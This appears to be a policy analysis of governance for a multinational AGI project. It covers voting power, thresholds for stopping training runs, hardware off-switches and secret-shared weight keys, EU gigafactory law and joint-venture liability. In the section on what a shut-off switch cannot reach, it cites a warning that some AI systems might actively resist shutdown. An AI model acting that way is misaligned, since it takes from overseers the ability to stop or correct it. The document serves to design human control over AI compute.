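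With 40% of the votes, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority. But on a board of twenty, seventeen governors could overrule it, so it needed three allies to block a decision and at least three to pass one. This gave the Europeans what they had asked for, which a limit on votes alone would not have done.

### The votes in an Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought is closer to the Intelsat of 1964. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing would receive another 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to non-founding members, including companies, whose shares would carry no votes.

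On ordinary decisions every member except the United States would be a dummy. Britain could double its investment without gaining any power over them.

In MacAskill's summary, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The other members could not pass one without the United States, since together they would have at most 48% of the votes. Any four founders could also block a major decision, because only five would be left to agree to it.

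How much the two-thirds vote adds to this depends on who holds the other 33% of the equity. The proposal leaves unclear whether unsold shares and shares owned by companies count towards the total, and whether the countries that receive the 10% could vote with it. The table assumes that only voting equity counts.

| Equity with votes, besides the founders' 67% | American share of the votes | Further equity the US needs for two-thirds |
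|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | None |
| The 10% for countries in good standing (companies buy the other 23%) | 68% | None |
| The 23% for sale (countries buy all of it) | 58% | 8 points |
| All 33% | 52% | 14.7 points |

In the first two cases, the United States alone has two-thirds of the votes until countries outside the founding group hold more than 11% of the voting equity. The two-thirds rule might therefore restrain nobody early in the project, before many countries have bought shares.

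If the total included all the equity, even shares without votes, and only the founders voted, the United States would need 14.7 of the other founders' 15 points. Each of the eight would then have a veto, unless its own share was below about a third of a point. New Zealand could therefore have a veto or no power at all, depending on which shares count towards the total in "two-thirds of the votes".

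The founders' head-count is a more reliable protection. If only founders vote and only voting equity counts, a major decision needs the United States and at least five of the other eight founders. Of the 512 possible combinations of founders, 93 meet that test. The United States is decisive in all 93 and each of the others in 35, which gives the United States a Banzhaf index of 25% and each of the others 9.4%. Together, the eight smaller founders have 22% of the votes but 75% of the voting power on major decisions, and no voting power on ordinary ones.

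But the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves out the head-count and requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. In the first two cases in the table, the United States could then choose the developer, release a model or amend the treaty without the support of any ally. It could also write the project's safety policy alone, which the two-thirds rule was meant to prevent. The omission is probably an oversight, since MacAskill presents the draft as a version of his own proposal, but a treaty that copied the text would also lack the head-count.

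Intelsat's negotiators avoided this problem by setting the threshold for a decision at 12.5 points above the largest member's vote, so Comsat always needed 12.5 points from other members, however large its share became. A consortium could use the same formula, or keep the head-count and write it into the treaty.

### What counts as a major decision

These protections apply only to decisions that the treaty classes as major. MacAskill's draft list includes the choice of developer, limits on the AI's constitution, the deployment of a model and the release of its weights. It does not include starting, pausing or ending a training run, so these would be ordinary decisions under the draft. The United States could therefore start a run that all eight other founders opposed and keep it going after they asked for a halt.

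The smaller founders would have a say before training, when the project chose a developer, and afterwards, when it decided whether to deploy the model. They would have no say between those two decisions. If the project refused to deploy the model, the developer might still be able to use it internally, depending on what "deploy" means.

The treaty would also let the project change the compute threshold above which members need permission for their own training runs. Neither changing the threshold nor granting permission is on the list, so an American majority could raise the threshold, or approve a risky run by an American company outside the project, even if every partner objected.

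The list begins with "include", so other decisions might count as major too, but the draft does not specify who would decide. If members settled the question by an ordinary vote, the United States would choose which decisions needed its partners' support. Intelsat's 1971 treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting the chairman rule on whether a question was substantive or procedural. Two-thirds of the governors present and voting could overrule the chairman. Each governor had one vote on this, so the largest member could not use its voting weight to settle the matter.

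The project's responsible scaling policy could fill part of the gap by specifying test results that require training to stop, though somebody would still have to decide whether a result met that standard. The draft classes "enforcement" of the project's agreements as a major decision. If this covers the scaling policy, members would need two-thirds of the votes to make a developer comply with it.

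### Blocking a run and stopping one

The obvious remedy, adding starting and stopping a training run to the list of major decisions, would let any four founders prevent a run that worried them but would make a run harder to stop once it had begun. A veto protects whatever is already happening, so the high threshold would then benefit members who wanted the run to continue. Four worried founders could not halt it. The United States could keep it going by voting no, and so could any four founders with money at stake, even if the United States wanted to stop.

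A power to veto action is therefore different from a power to force a pause. A consortium can let a veto force a pause by making its approvals expire. For example, it could authorise a run for 30 days at a time and treat each extension as a major decision. If the members failed to agree on an extension, the run would stop. ITER's hold points work in a similar way.

To compare the effects of the three rules, suppose that test results from a dangerous run are ambiguous, so that each of the nine founders has an independent 50% chance of wanting to stop. Suppose also that only founders vote, that only their equity counts, and that major decisions need both the two-thirds vote and the head-count.

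| Rule | What it takes to stop the run | Chance that the run stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is an ordinary decision | The United States | 50% |
| Stopping is a major decision | The United States and five other founders | 18% |
| Continuing is a major decision | The United States, or four other founders | 82% |

Requiring approval to continue would cause few needless halts under the same assumptions. If each founder had a 5% chance of wrongly opposing a harmless run, each renewal would carry about a 5% chance of a needless halt. That is almost the same as if the United States decided alone, because four other founders would rarely make the same mistake at once. The risk would grow with the number of renewals, and a run that needed three would have about a 14% chance of being halted needlessly.

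Founders would not always vote on safety alone. Four of them could threaten to block a renewal unless they received more chips or a bigger share of the profits, a drawback that Buchanan and Tullock expected of high voting thresholds. The US government might refuse to join on those terms, or insist on a way to get past a deadlock.

Intelsat's 60-day rule, one such workaround, favoured action, which made sense when delay meant launching satellites late. In an AI consortium, the same rule would let the majority proceed with a dangerous run after waiting two months, and the objectors might need longer than that to establish whether they were right. If objections have to lapse at all, an independent reviewer could decide when, since a fixed deadline would apply however serious the danger.

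The United States would also have to respect a vote that it lost. With half of the project's compute on American soil, partners who refused to renew a run could otherwise stop only the machines they were able to switch off themselves.

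## Can members stop the machines? Hosting, shut-off switches and divided keys

The number of machines the partners could switch off depends on where the project puts them and how it builds them. A host government can take over a data centre on its territory regardless of the treaty's voting rules. In his proposal for Forethought, MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the data centres once the project had created AGI, and he suggests three safeguards. The founders would spread the data centres across their territories, the leaders of every founding country would have access to shut-off switches, and unlocking the model weights would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

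His draft treaty contains only the first of these, and mentions neither the switches nor the divided control of the weights.

### Spreading the machines

If the eight smaller founders split their half of the compute equally, each would host about 6% of the chips. Suppose the United States seized its half during a training run that needed six more months on all the chips. The partners could shut down their machines, but the run could continue on the American ones and finish in about a year, assuming speed falls in proportion to the number of chips. Spreading out the chips would delay the United States by about six months without stopping it, and the partners could use that time to negotiate or to withhold new chips.

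This assumes that one run can use all the sites at once. The chips in a large run exchange data constantly, which is much easier inside one building. Ansari's 2026 review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, but it is unclear whether such methods can train the most advanced models. If they can't, the project would have to put its largest run at one site, and that site's host would control the run even if it had only a small share of the project's chips.

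A British minister who wants to shut down the consortium's chips in Britain also needs staff on site who will obey the order, and a way to cut the power that doesn't depend on the operator's headquarters in another country.

### Switches for every founder

A switch that worked on all the sites would let New Zealand stop machines in Texas. In a footnote to the newsletter version of his Forethought proposal, *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept this. He offers a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own chips at any time if it thought the others were breaking the agreement.

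A founder that owned 5% of the leading cluster projected for 2028 would have to destroy about $1 billion of its own property to carry out its threat, and the run could continue on the other 95%. The threat would be believable only in a grave crisis, and would have much more effect if several founders acted together. An ordinary off-switch is easier to use because the owner can turn the chips on again.

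### Dividing the key

Encryption scrambles the weights so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read them. MacAskill suggests dividing control with a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which gives each founder a piece of information that is useless until enough founders combine theirs.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each country one point on it. Britain gets (1, 10), Japan gets (2, 13) and Canada gets (3, 16). Britain and Japan together can see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so it crosses the axis at 7. Britain alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through its point can cross the axis at any height.

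To require six countries out of nine, the designer replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems also use much larger numbers and a special form of arithmetic, so that even five points reveal nothing.

Under this rule, opening the model would take six of the nine founders, so any four could keep it locked. The five founders that already share intelligence, including the United States, could not open it on their own. If three founders lost their pieces of the key, the other six could still open the model, but if four lost theirs, nobody could open it again.

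A divided key protects weights in storage. Chips have to read the weights to train or run a model, so a government that seized a site in the middle of a run might find the weights unlocked. To prevent this, the founders would need chips that hide their contents even from whoever controls the building.

### When the most mistaken judge decides

Shut-off switches create a different risk if any founder can use them alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each person can take an action that affects everyone. All want what is best for the group, but each may misjudge the effects. If anyone can act alone, the person most mistaken about a harmful action is the one who takes it. By the same formula as for scrutiny by several members, if each of four people has a 16% chance of wrongly favouring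 the action, the chance that at least one takes it is about half.

The curse also applies when any one member can block something worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. If every founder could use the switch, the most pessimistic of the nine would decide whether the run continued, even if the other eight had good reason to think it safe.

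A founder can partly correct for this by asking why the others have not acted. If eight governments have studied the same test results and see no reason to stop, the ninth may have misread the results. But the others' silence is weak evidence if each is waiting for another to object, as in Diekmann's game. A vote would show what each government thinks, and majority voting is one of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest.

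Some writers think the curse is overstated. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that it affects all decision-makers as such. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. A lone founder that wanted to stop a run could likewise be right, but it could also try to persuade two others, which suggests requiring more than one founder but less than a majority to stop a run.

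### How many founders should it take to stop a run?

Suppose each of the nine founders has a 5% chance of wanting to stop a harmless run and a 60% chance of wanting to stop a dangerous one, and that they judge independently. The chance that at least k of them want to stop is

Σ C(9, j) pʲ(1 − p)⁹⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = 9

where p is 0.05 for the harmless run and 0.6 for the dangerous one, and C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j founders from nine.

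| Founders needed to stop | Chance of stopping a harmless run | Chance of stopping a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 7% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 90% |
| 6 | Almost 0% | 48% |
| 9 | Almost 0% | 1% |

Requiring three founders to agree on a stop, instead of one, prevents nearly all mistaken stops and lowers the chance of a justified stop by less than three percentage points. Requiring six is worse than leaving the decision to one founder chosen in advance, who would stop a dangerous run 60% of the time.

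The risk of a needless halt grows with the number of false alarms. If ten harmless test results in a year each gave the founders a reason to consider stopping, at least one needless halt would be almost certain under the one-founder rule, compared with a chance of about 8% under the three-founder rule.

All these figures assume that the founders judge independently, but those that share intelligence would not. In the extreme case, the five founders that share intelligence always reach the same conclusion, right or wrong, so they can stop a run by themselves under the three-founder rule. The chance of a mistaken stop then rises from 0.8% to 5%, and the chance of a justified one falls from 97% to 79%, because the nine governments supply only five separate judgments.

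Pressure within an alliance also means that founders' decisions are no longer independent, since it affects many of them at once. If the largest member threatened to punish anyone who used the switch, each founder's chance of acting against a dangerous run might fall from 60% to 20%. The chance that three of them acted would then be 26%. A secret ballot might help if the largest member could not work out who had voted to stop.

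### Few to stop, many to restart

A mistaken halt wastes money, but members can reverse it, whereas they may be unable to reverse the damage from a dangerous run. This is the argument for letting a few founders stop a run but requiring many to restart it.

Suppose three founders can stop a run, six must agree to restart it, and members are as likely to be right about restarting as about stopping. After a mistaken halt, each founder has a 95% chance of wanting to restart, so the chance that at least six do is over 99.9%. After a justified halt, each has a 40% chance of wrongly wanting to restart, so the chance that at least six do is about 10%. Requiring six votes to restart would therefore rarely keep a harmless run switched off, unless some founders withheld their votes to bargain for other things.

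The same three founders could stop the run again as soon as it restarted. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when an action is reversible, people who disagree about it can end up wastefully undoing each other's decisions. To avoid this, the founders would need to agree on what counts as a new reason to stop.

The opposite rule also has supporters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses chips that need a regularly renewed licence to operate. In one version, a licence from any one of several major states would be enough, so a chip could be disabled only if all of them agreed. Using the figures above, requiring all nine founders to agree would stop a dangerous run only 1% of the time.

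Aarne and Petrie are mainly concerned with a worldwide system, in which a government might try to switch off a rival's economy. That fear is reasonable when the chips belong to someone else and do many kinds of work, but less persuasive for a jointly owned site that trains one dangerous model, where the members have more to fear from a run they cannot stop. They also describe a compromise for updating the rules the chips enforce. All the major states would have to approve a change, but a majority could extend the existing rules, so that no single state could hold the system hostage.

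### What the hardware can do

A shut-off signal cannot reliably reach chips that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes chips that need renewed permission to keep working. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling an essential function such as adding numbers or routing data. A circuit would generate a random number, and whoever held the secret key would sign it to create a licence valid for that number only. The licence would give the circuit an allowance that fell with every operation. When the allowance reached zero, the function would stop and the chip could no longer compute correctly. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

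He proposes that several independent parties hold the keys, so that a thief who robbed only one of them could not issue licences. In a consortium, the same arrangement could enforce the three-founder rule. If each licence needed signatures from seven of the nine founders, any three could stop the machines by declining to sign.

But forgetting to sign would have the same effect as refusing. If each founder had a 5% chance of missing a deadline, the chance that three or more missed it would be 0.8% per renewal. With a renewal every three days, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about 64%. Longer licences would make this less likely, but would also let the chips run for longer after the founders had decided to stop them. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection.

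Nobody is publicly known to have built such a chip. In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware off-switches as needing research and development, meaning on his scale that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He gave his lowest rating, "speculative", to the scheme Sastry and colleagues described, in which several parties would have to sign before a training run could start. Designers have yet to settle who would sign, how to manage the keys and what happens when a signatory does not reply. Ansari also considered remote disabling politically speculative, because many states would refuse to give others that power over them.

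Ansari expects the tools that a treaty would need most to take six to eight years or more, including about four years for the new chips to become widespread after companies have developed them. He based the ratings on his own reading of published work, not a survey of engineers, and secret projects may be further ahead. Other assessments are also cautious. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) identifies engineering and integration as the main barrier to hardware controls. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure with its own processor to monitor each AI chip, but says early versions may have to compromise on security.

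Some of the parts needed for a shut-off switch already exist. The H100 can check that its internal software carries a valid signature and prove to an outsider what it is running. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, and Ansari describes a similar scheme in which an AI chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. But the H100's protections are meant for cloud customers who share machines, and they don't protect the chip from physical attack by its owner. Ansari also reports that the H100's system for hiding data from the owner doesn't cover work spread over many chips, which includes all frontier training. That limit may be out of date, since his source is the 2025 work on tamper-proof enclosures, and Nvidia had suggested it would add multi-chip coverage in its next generation.

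A complete shutdown may also be more than the members want. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a shutdown disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes chips that can slow AI down by degrees. A consortium could use such chips to let one founder slow a run while the others examine that founder's evidence, and still require three founders to stop it.

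For now, a consortium would have to rely on less advanced methods. Cloud companies already suspend customers' accounts, and inspectors can visit a data centre without any new technology. Members could also post their own staff at each site with authority to cut the power, but the host country's police could remove those staff.

### What a switch cannot reach

If the host removed the foreign staff and disconnected the site, chips of the kind Petrie proposes would still stop when their licences ran out. To restart them, the host would have to defeat their security circuits. Ansari thinks a state laboratory could alter individual chips, but that altering thousands would be too expensive even for a government. He is more worried about a hidden weakness added during design or manufacture, because it could affect every chip in a production run. This is a particular problem for Forethought's project,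 since its main host is also home to Nvidia.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. They also recommend thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices and inspectors tested one in every thousand finished devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one altered device, though they would still have to recognise the alteration.

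A shut-off switch on the consortium's chips cannot disable a copy of the weights on someone else's chips. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that it may be impossible to keep determined states from stealing weights without government help. A consortium would have that help, but one of the governments providing it might also steal the weights. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, which may make a theft easier to notice.

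Even without a theft, it may be hard to shut down a model once people depend on it. If the model runs only on the consortium's machines, the members can withdraw it from every user at once, but those users may include hospitals and power companies. The Singapore Consensus discusses ways to pass tasks such as driving to specialised safety systems after a shutdown. It also warns that some AI systems might actively prevent people from shutting them down.

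Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow certain approved uses, such as running a model that the authorities had confirmed was safe. Hospitals could then rely on the model even if the founders fell out. But the approval would be irrevocable, so the founders could not use the switch to stop the model if they later discovered it was dangerous.

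## What EU law asks of a multinational AI computing centre

The founders in MacAskill's proposal would need a new treaty and new kinds of chip before they could stop one another's machines. The European Union already has a binding law on AI computing centres that several countries pay for together, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). It took effect in January 2026 and covers "AI gigafactories", sites large enough to develop and run very large models.

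Nobody has built a gigafactory under these rules yet, so the rules are untested. They show what governments cared about when they negotiated them: where the machines are located, who owns them, which foreigners may use them and how much computing time each funder gets. A separate law, the AI Act of 2024, covers dangerous models and places the duties on whoever puts a model on the market.

### The chain from funder to user

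The Regulation extends the work of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys Europe's public supercomputers. Six kinds of party take part in a gigafactory.

| Party | Who it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Joint Undertaking | The EU, the participating states and some private members | Chooses the winning bids and signs the contracts |
| Participating states | Countries in EuroHPC that put money into a particular site | At least match the EU's money and help oversee the site |
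| Consortium | Companies and public bodies under a joint agreement, or a new company | Builds and runs the site, and pays for most of it |
| Coordinator | A legal entity under EU control | Represents the consortium and leads its work |
| Hosting entity | A body that the consortium designates, established in an EU country | Hosts and operates the machines |
| Users | Laboratories, businesses and public bodies | Train and run models |

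The hosting entity is therefore the operator, and a laboratory that trains a model on the site is only a user. Another company may operate between them, because EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) allow large cloud companies to take a block of the capacity, run it with "operational autonomy" and sell services to their own customers.

During negotiations, governments widened the law to allow a gigafactory with sites in several countries, according to a Council of the European Union note on the talks, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). Such a gigafactory must have a single consortium, at least one hosting entity, or operator, in each host country, and at least one full-sized site. A gigafactory spread over Finland, Sweden and Estonia would therefore have at least three operators.

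### What the money buys

The EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure. The participating states must together pay at least as much. The consortium covers the rest, along with all the running costs. If the infrastructure cost €3 billion, the EU could contribute up to €510 million, and the states would have to at least match its contribution. If the EU and the states each paid €510 million, the consortium would pay the remaining €1.98 billion.

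The Regulation lets the EU use its share either to help buy the machines or to commit to buying computing time of the same value. If it helps buy the machines, the Joint Undertaking owns the corresponding part of them for at least five years. The tender uses the commitment to buy computing time, so the governments would be customers rather than owners. EuroHPC JU says their role is intended to be limited to that of a "strategic anchor customer".

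Each state gets computing time in proportion to what it pays. These hours are only part of the site's capacity, and the consortium sells the rest. A government can decide how to use its own hours, but buying them gives it no say over a laboratory that rents other chips in the same building.

### Votes in proportion to money

The Statutes of the Joint Undertaking, published on EUR-Lex with the original 2021 regulation, require its Governing Board to seek consensus before it votes. In a vote, the EU holds 50% of the votes and must cast them as a block. The 2026 amendment keeps this share, since it distributes only "the remaining 50%" among the states.

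The states divide their half of the votes differently depending on the subject. To choose the winning consortia, the Board needs the EU's vote and the votes of at least 55% of the participating EU countries, representing at least 65% of the total population of those participating countries. On matters related to a site's public governance body, through which governments oversee that site, each state's votes are proportional to the money it has committed to the site. These decisions need 75% of all votes, including those of absent members, so being absent has the same effect as voting no.

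No such decision can pass without the EU, because the states together hold only 50 of the 100 votes. If the EU is in favour, the decision still needs 25 votes from the states, so states that provide at least half of the national money must support it.

| How the states split the national contribution | Their votes out of 100 | Who can pass a decision with the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 30, 15, 5 | The first state alone |
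| 40%, 35%, 25% | 20, 17.5, 12.5 | Any two states |
| 60%, 40% | 30, 20 | The first state alone |
| 50%, 50% | 25, 25 | Either state alone |

In the first case, the two smaller contributors pay 40% of the national money but have no influence. The EU and the largest state can outvote them, and without the largest state, their 20 votes and the EU's 50 are too few to pass a decision. In the second case, the smallest contributing state has as much power as the largest. The Banzhaf index gives each of the three states 20% of the voting power and the EU 40%.

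The third case is an example in EuroHPC JU's tender, in which two countries share the €200 million that a large site needs from states in its first phase. One would pay €120 million and the other €80 million. The second country would get 40% of the states' computing time but no power in these votes. If each paid €100 million, neither would have a veto, and the EU could go ahead with whichever of them agreed.

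These are votes of the Governing Board. The public governance body may make decisions differently, because the Regulation leaves its composition and working arrangements to a hosting agreement between the Joint Undertaking and the coordinator. A small contributor could ask for that agreement to include equal votes in the body, or a right to call in outside experts.

It would gain little from withholding money, as Sastry and colleagues suggested. Under the Statutes, a member that defaults on its financial commitments loses its vote until it pays.

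### Three matters that need approval

The public governance body consists of representatives of the European Commission and the states that fund the site. The consortium otherwise manages the site itself, but it needs the body's explicit approval in advance for three things:

- access agreements with entities from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security;
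- substantial changes to the legal and financial structure or control of the gigafactory, such as a new ultimate owner or the relocation of critical assets outside the EU;
- a significant change in the gigafactory's strategic purpose.

Starting, pausing or ending a training run is not on the list. If the laboratory in the invented case were French, the governance body would probably have nothing to approve. If it were American, the body might have to approve the rental agreement, but it would do so before training began, when nobody could be sure what the model would be able to do. The body would also be considering whether the agreement threatened the EU's interests, and would give little thought to water companies on another continent.

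The tender goes further on users than the Regulation does. EuroHPC JU requires each site to screen all requests for access, including those from customers of the cloud companies that rent a block of capacity. The governance body will regularly monitor what types of users the site has and how well the screening works, and can suggest improvements. Screening would help keep out a hostile government or a company hiding its owners, but it is less useful against a respectable laboratory that trains a dangerous model by accident.

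For models, the tender requires the project to comply with the AI Act. Sites must also take extra security measures to keep sensitive work, such as research with military uses, confidential and intact. At the highest of three service levels, a site would offer ready-made models along with safety filters and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act. These would help a cautious customer, but offering them would not require a laboratory to show its test results to the operator.

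Confidentiality is one of the selling points. EuroHPC JU wants companies and public authorities to be certain that they alone will control their models and data. A hospital would rightly insist on this, but such control makes it harder for an operator to check a customer's model for dangerous abilities.

The hosting agreement could fill the gap. The Regulation requires it to set detailed conditions of access and to provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the EU to protect its strategic interests and security. Either clause could include a duty to report alarming test results or a right to suspend a run, but the Regulation requires neither. The hosting entity must report yearly, but only on how the EU's own computing time was used.

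Model safety does not seem to have been a main topic of the negotiations. The Council's note lists eight main changes to the Commission's proposal, on subjects such as procurement, voting and foreign participation, and none concerns what a model might do. This may be because the governments thought the AI Act already dealt with model safety.

### Liability for money and for harm

If a gigafactory has sites in several countries, each hosting entity is "severally responsible" to the EU for the EU money it receives. In the tender's example, a project with 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another would split €200 million of EU money into €160 million and €40 million. If the smaller site's operator broke its contract and had to repay everything, the EU could claim the €40 million only from that operator, not from the larger site's. The amount at risk would usually be smaller, because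 the EU plans to pay in instalments over five years as it receives the computing time.

This rule protects the EU's budget and doesn't cover harm to outsiders. For other losses, the consortium agreement must specify how the hosting entities divide liability, and it must also set out their technical, operational, regulatory and financial responsibilities. Most proposals for international AI projects require less. But the members can choose any division, and the Regulation, unlike nuclear law, does not channel liability to one operator.

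The water companies could not rely on the consortium agreement, and the hosting agreement would probably not help them either. The hosting agreement needs to cover liability for operating the gigafactory only "where appropriate". Its parties are the Joint Undertaking and the coordinator, although the EU's Court of Justice decides disputes under it. The water companies would have to sue under ordinary national law and show that a particular operator or laboratory was at fault. They could not claim under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, because those rules compensate only individuals.

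### Who answers for the model

The AI Act places its main duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. In the invented case, the provider is the laboratory. The hosting entity does not become a provider by renting out chips or paying for them.

The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Suppose the laboratory rented 20,000 chips, half of the minimum for a large gigafactory in its first phase, and each performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The training run would pass the threshold after about two weeks and use six times that number of operations in three months.

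The laboratory would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it would. It would also have to test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce any systemic risks. It would have to report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The laboratory would be responsible for this protection even in the hosting entity's building, so it would need a contract that secures the operator's help.

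It is less clear who is responsible when members of a consortium train a model together. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that the provider would usually be the coordinator, though in some cases it might be the consortium itself. A gigafactory could therefore have two coordinators, one for the site and one for the model. It would help if the founders named the provider before training starts.

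A hosting entity can also take on duties of its own. If it built a chatbot on one of its ready-made models and offered the chatbot under its own name, it would be the chatbot's provider. The provider of the underlying model would keep its separate duties.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider. It can also evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, if necessary with access to the source code. It can require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

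This comes close to safety accountability in Bovens's sense, and it works the same way however many countries paid for the chips. But the Commission's powers are over the provider. It cannot order a hosting entity to cut the power during a run, and the Act contains nothing like ITER's hold points.

The location of the chips does not determine whether the Act applies, either. A laboratory that trained its model in Finland but released it only in Asia might have no obligations under the Act. A hosting agreement could still make safety tests a condition of using the chips, wherever the laboratory planned to release the model.

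### The Commission as investor and inspector

The Commission would both help govern any gigafactory and enforce the AI Act against the providers that train there. It casts the EU's half of the votes in the Joint Undertaking and sits on every site's public governance body, whereas France's nuclear regulator had no such stake in ITER.

The conflict is milder than that of an inspector with shares in the developer, because the Commission would not profit from selling a model. It would be sharper for models that the EU sponsored. The Regulation allows the Joint Undertaking to give part of the EU's computing time free of charge to European projects that develop open frontier models. The Commission might then have to restrict a model that it had promoted as a European success, and that anyone could already have downloaded. (The AI Act relaxes some duties for open models, but not for those with systemic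 risk.)

Safeguards include a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the Court of Justice, where providers can challenge the Commission's fines. Providers have good reason to go to court over a decision that is too strict, but outsiders would find it much harder to challenge the Commission for doing too little.

### The tender so far

The Joint Undertaking published its call for tenders on 30 July 2026. It plans to support up to four medium-sized gigafactories and three large ones. Each medium-sized site would start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 H100 chips and grow to at least 75,000, while each large site would start with at least 40,000 and grow to at least 100,000. If all seven are built, they would have at least 220,000 chips in the first phase and 600,000 in the second. Abecassis and colleagues had expected five sites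 with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, which now looks too optimistic.

The headline figure is €30 billion, of which the EU and its member states would provide up to €10 billion, though much of that is uncertain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's firm commitment at around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Under the tender, the EU could add up to €4 billion in the second phase, depending on its next long-term budget.

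Eighteen countries have signed the joint procurement agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. They include France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden, but not the Netherlands, Belgium or Austria. Each signatory makes a financial commitment in the agreement, and the Regulation requires host countries to commit their money before a call opens.

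Even so, some governments needed more time. A 5 November update in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December 2026 for large sites and to 4 February 2027 for medium-sized sites. The second date is meant to let all member states finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments.

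ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that an earlier, informal call drew 77 proposals, with potential sites in ten countries. One group formed for the actual tender, AIGF Northern, covers the Nordic and Baltic region. ITPro's *Nokia and Nscale team up on new Nordic AI compute consortium* names Nokia, Nscale and the Swedish telecoms company Telia among its founders, with support from the Finnish cloud company Verda and the Estonian battery maker Skeleton. The group wants to connect existing sites across the region, but the tender would still require at least one of them to grow to 75,000 chips.

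All the bidders will depend on chips from the United States, which is not a member (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware. An American export ban could therefore delay a gigafactory's expansion, whatever its governance body decided.

The Commission originally expected to choose the winners by early 2027. Choosing the medium-sized sites will probably take longer now that bids for them are not due until February. A site must open within 18 months of signing its contract, so one that signed in late 2027 could open as late as mid-2029.

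If AIGF Northern won with sites in several countries, the governments' influence would depend on how they split the cost. For example, if Finland provided more than half of the national money, it and the EU could pass any decision that needs 75% of the votes without Sweden or Estonia.

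## How partners in joint ventures have handled safety

Estonia would then be much like a non-operating partner, which owns part of a joint venture that another partner or a separate company runs. Oil, mining and nuclear companies have had such partners for decades, and some of their ventures have gone badly wrong. Courts and official inquiries have examined what those partners knew, what they could have done and what they had to pay.

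### The Macondo well: two partners without a say

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in American history. BP operated the well and owned 65% of it. Anadarko, a Texas oil company, owned 25%, and MOEX, a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Mitsui, owned 10%.

Anadarko, one of BP's two partners in the well that caused the Gulf oil spill, paid its share of the cost but had no say in operations, according to Biz New Orleans' *Gulf Oil Spill*. People who sued over the spill alleged that both partners could follow the well's data while BP drilled. Carl Barbier, the federal judge in New Orleans, nevertheless dismissed the negligence claims against the partners in 2011, because a partner without operational control had no duty to step in. In 2014 he put 67% of the fault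 on BP, 30% on Transocean, which owned the rig, and 3% on Halliburton, which had cemented the well.

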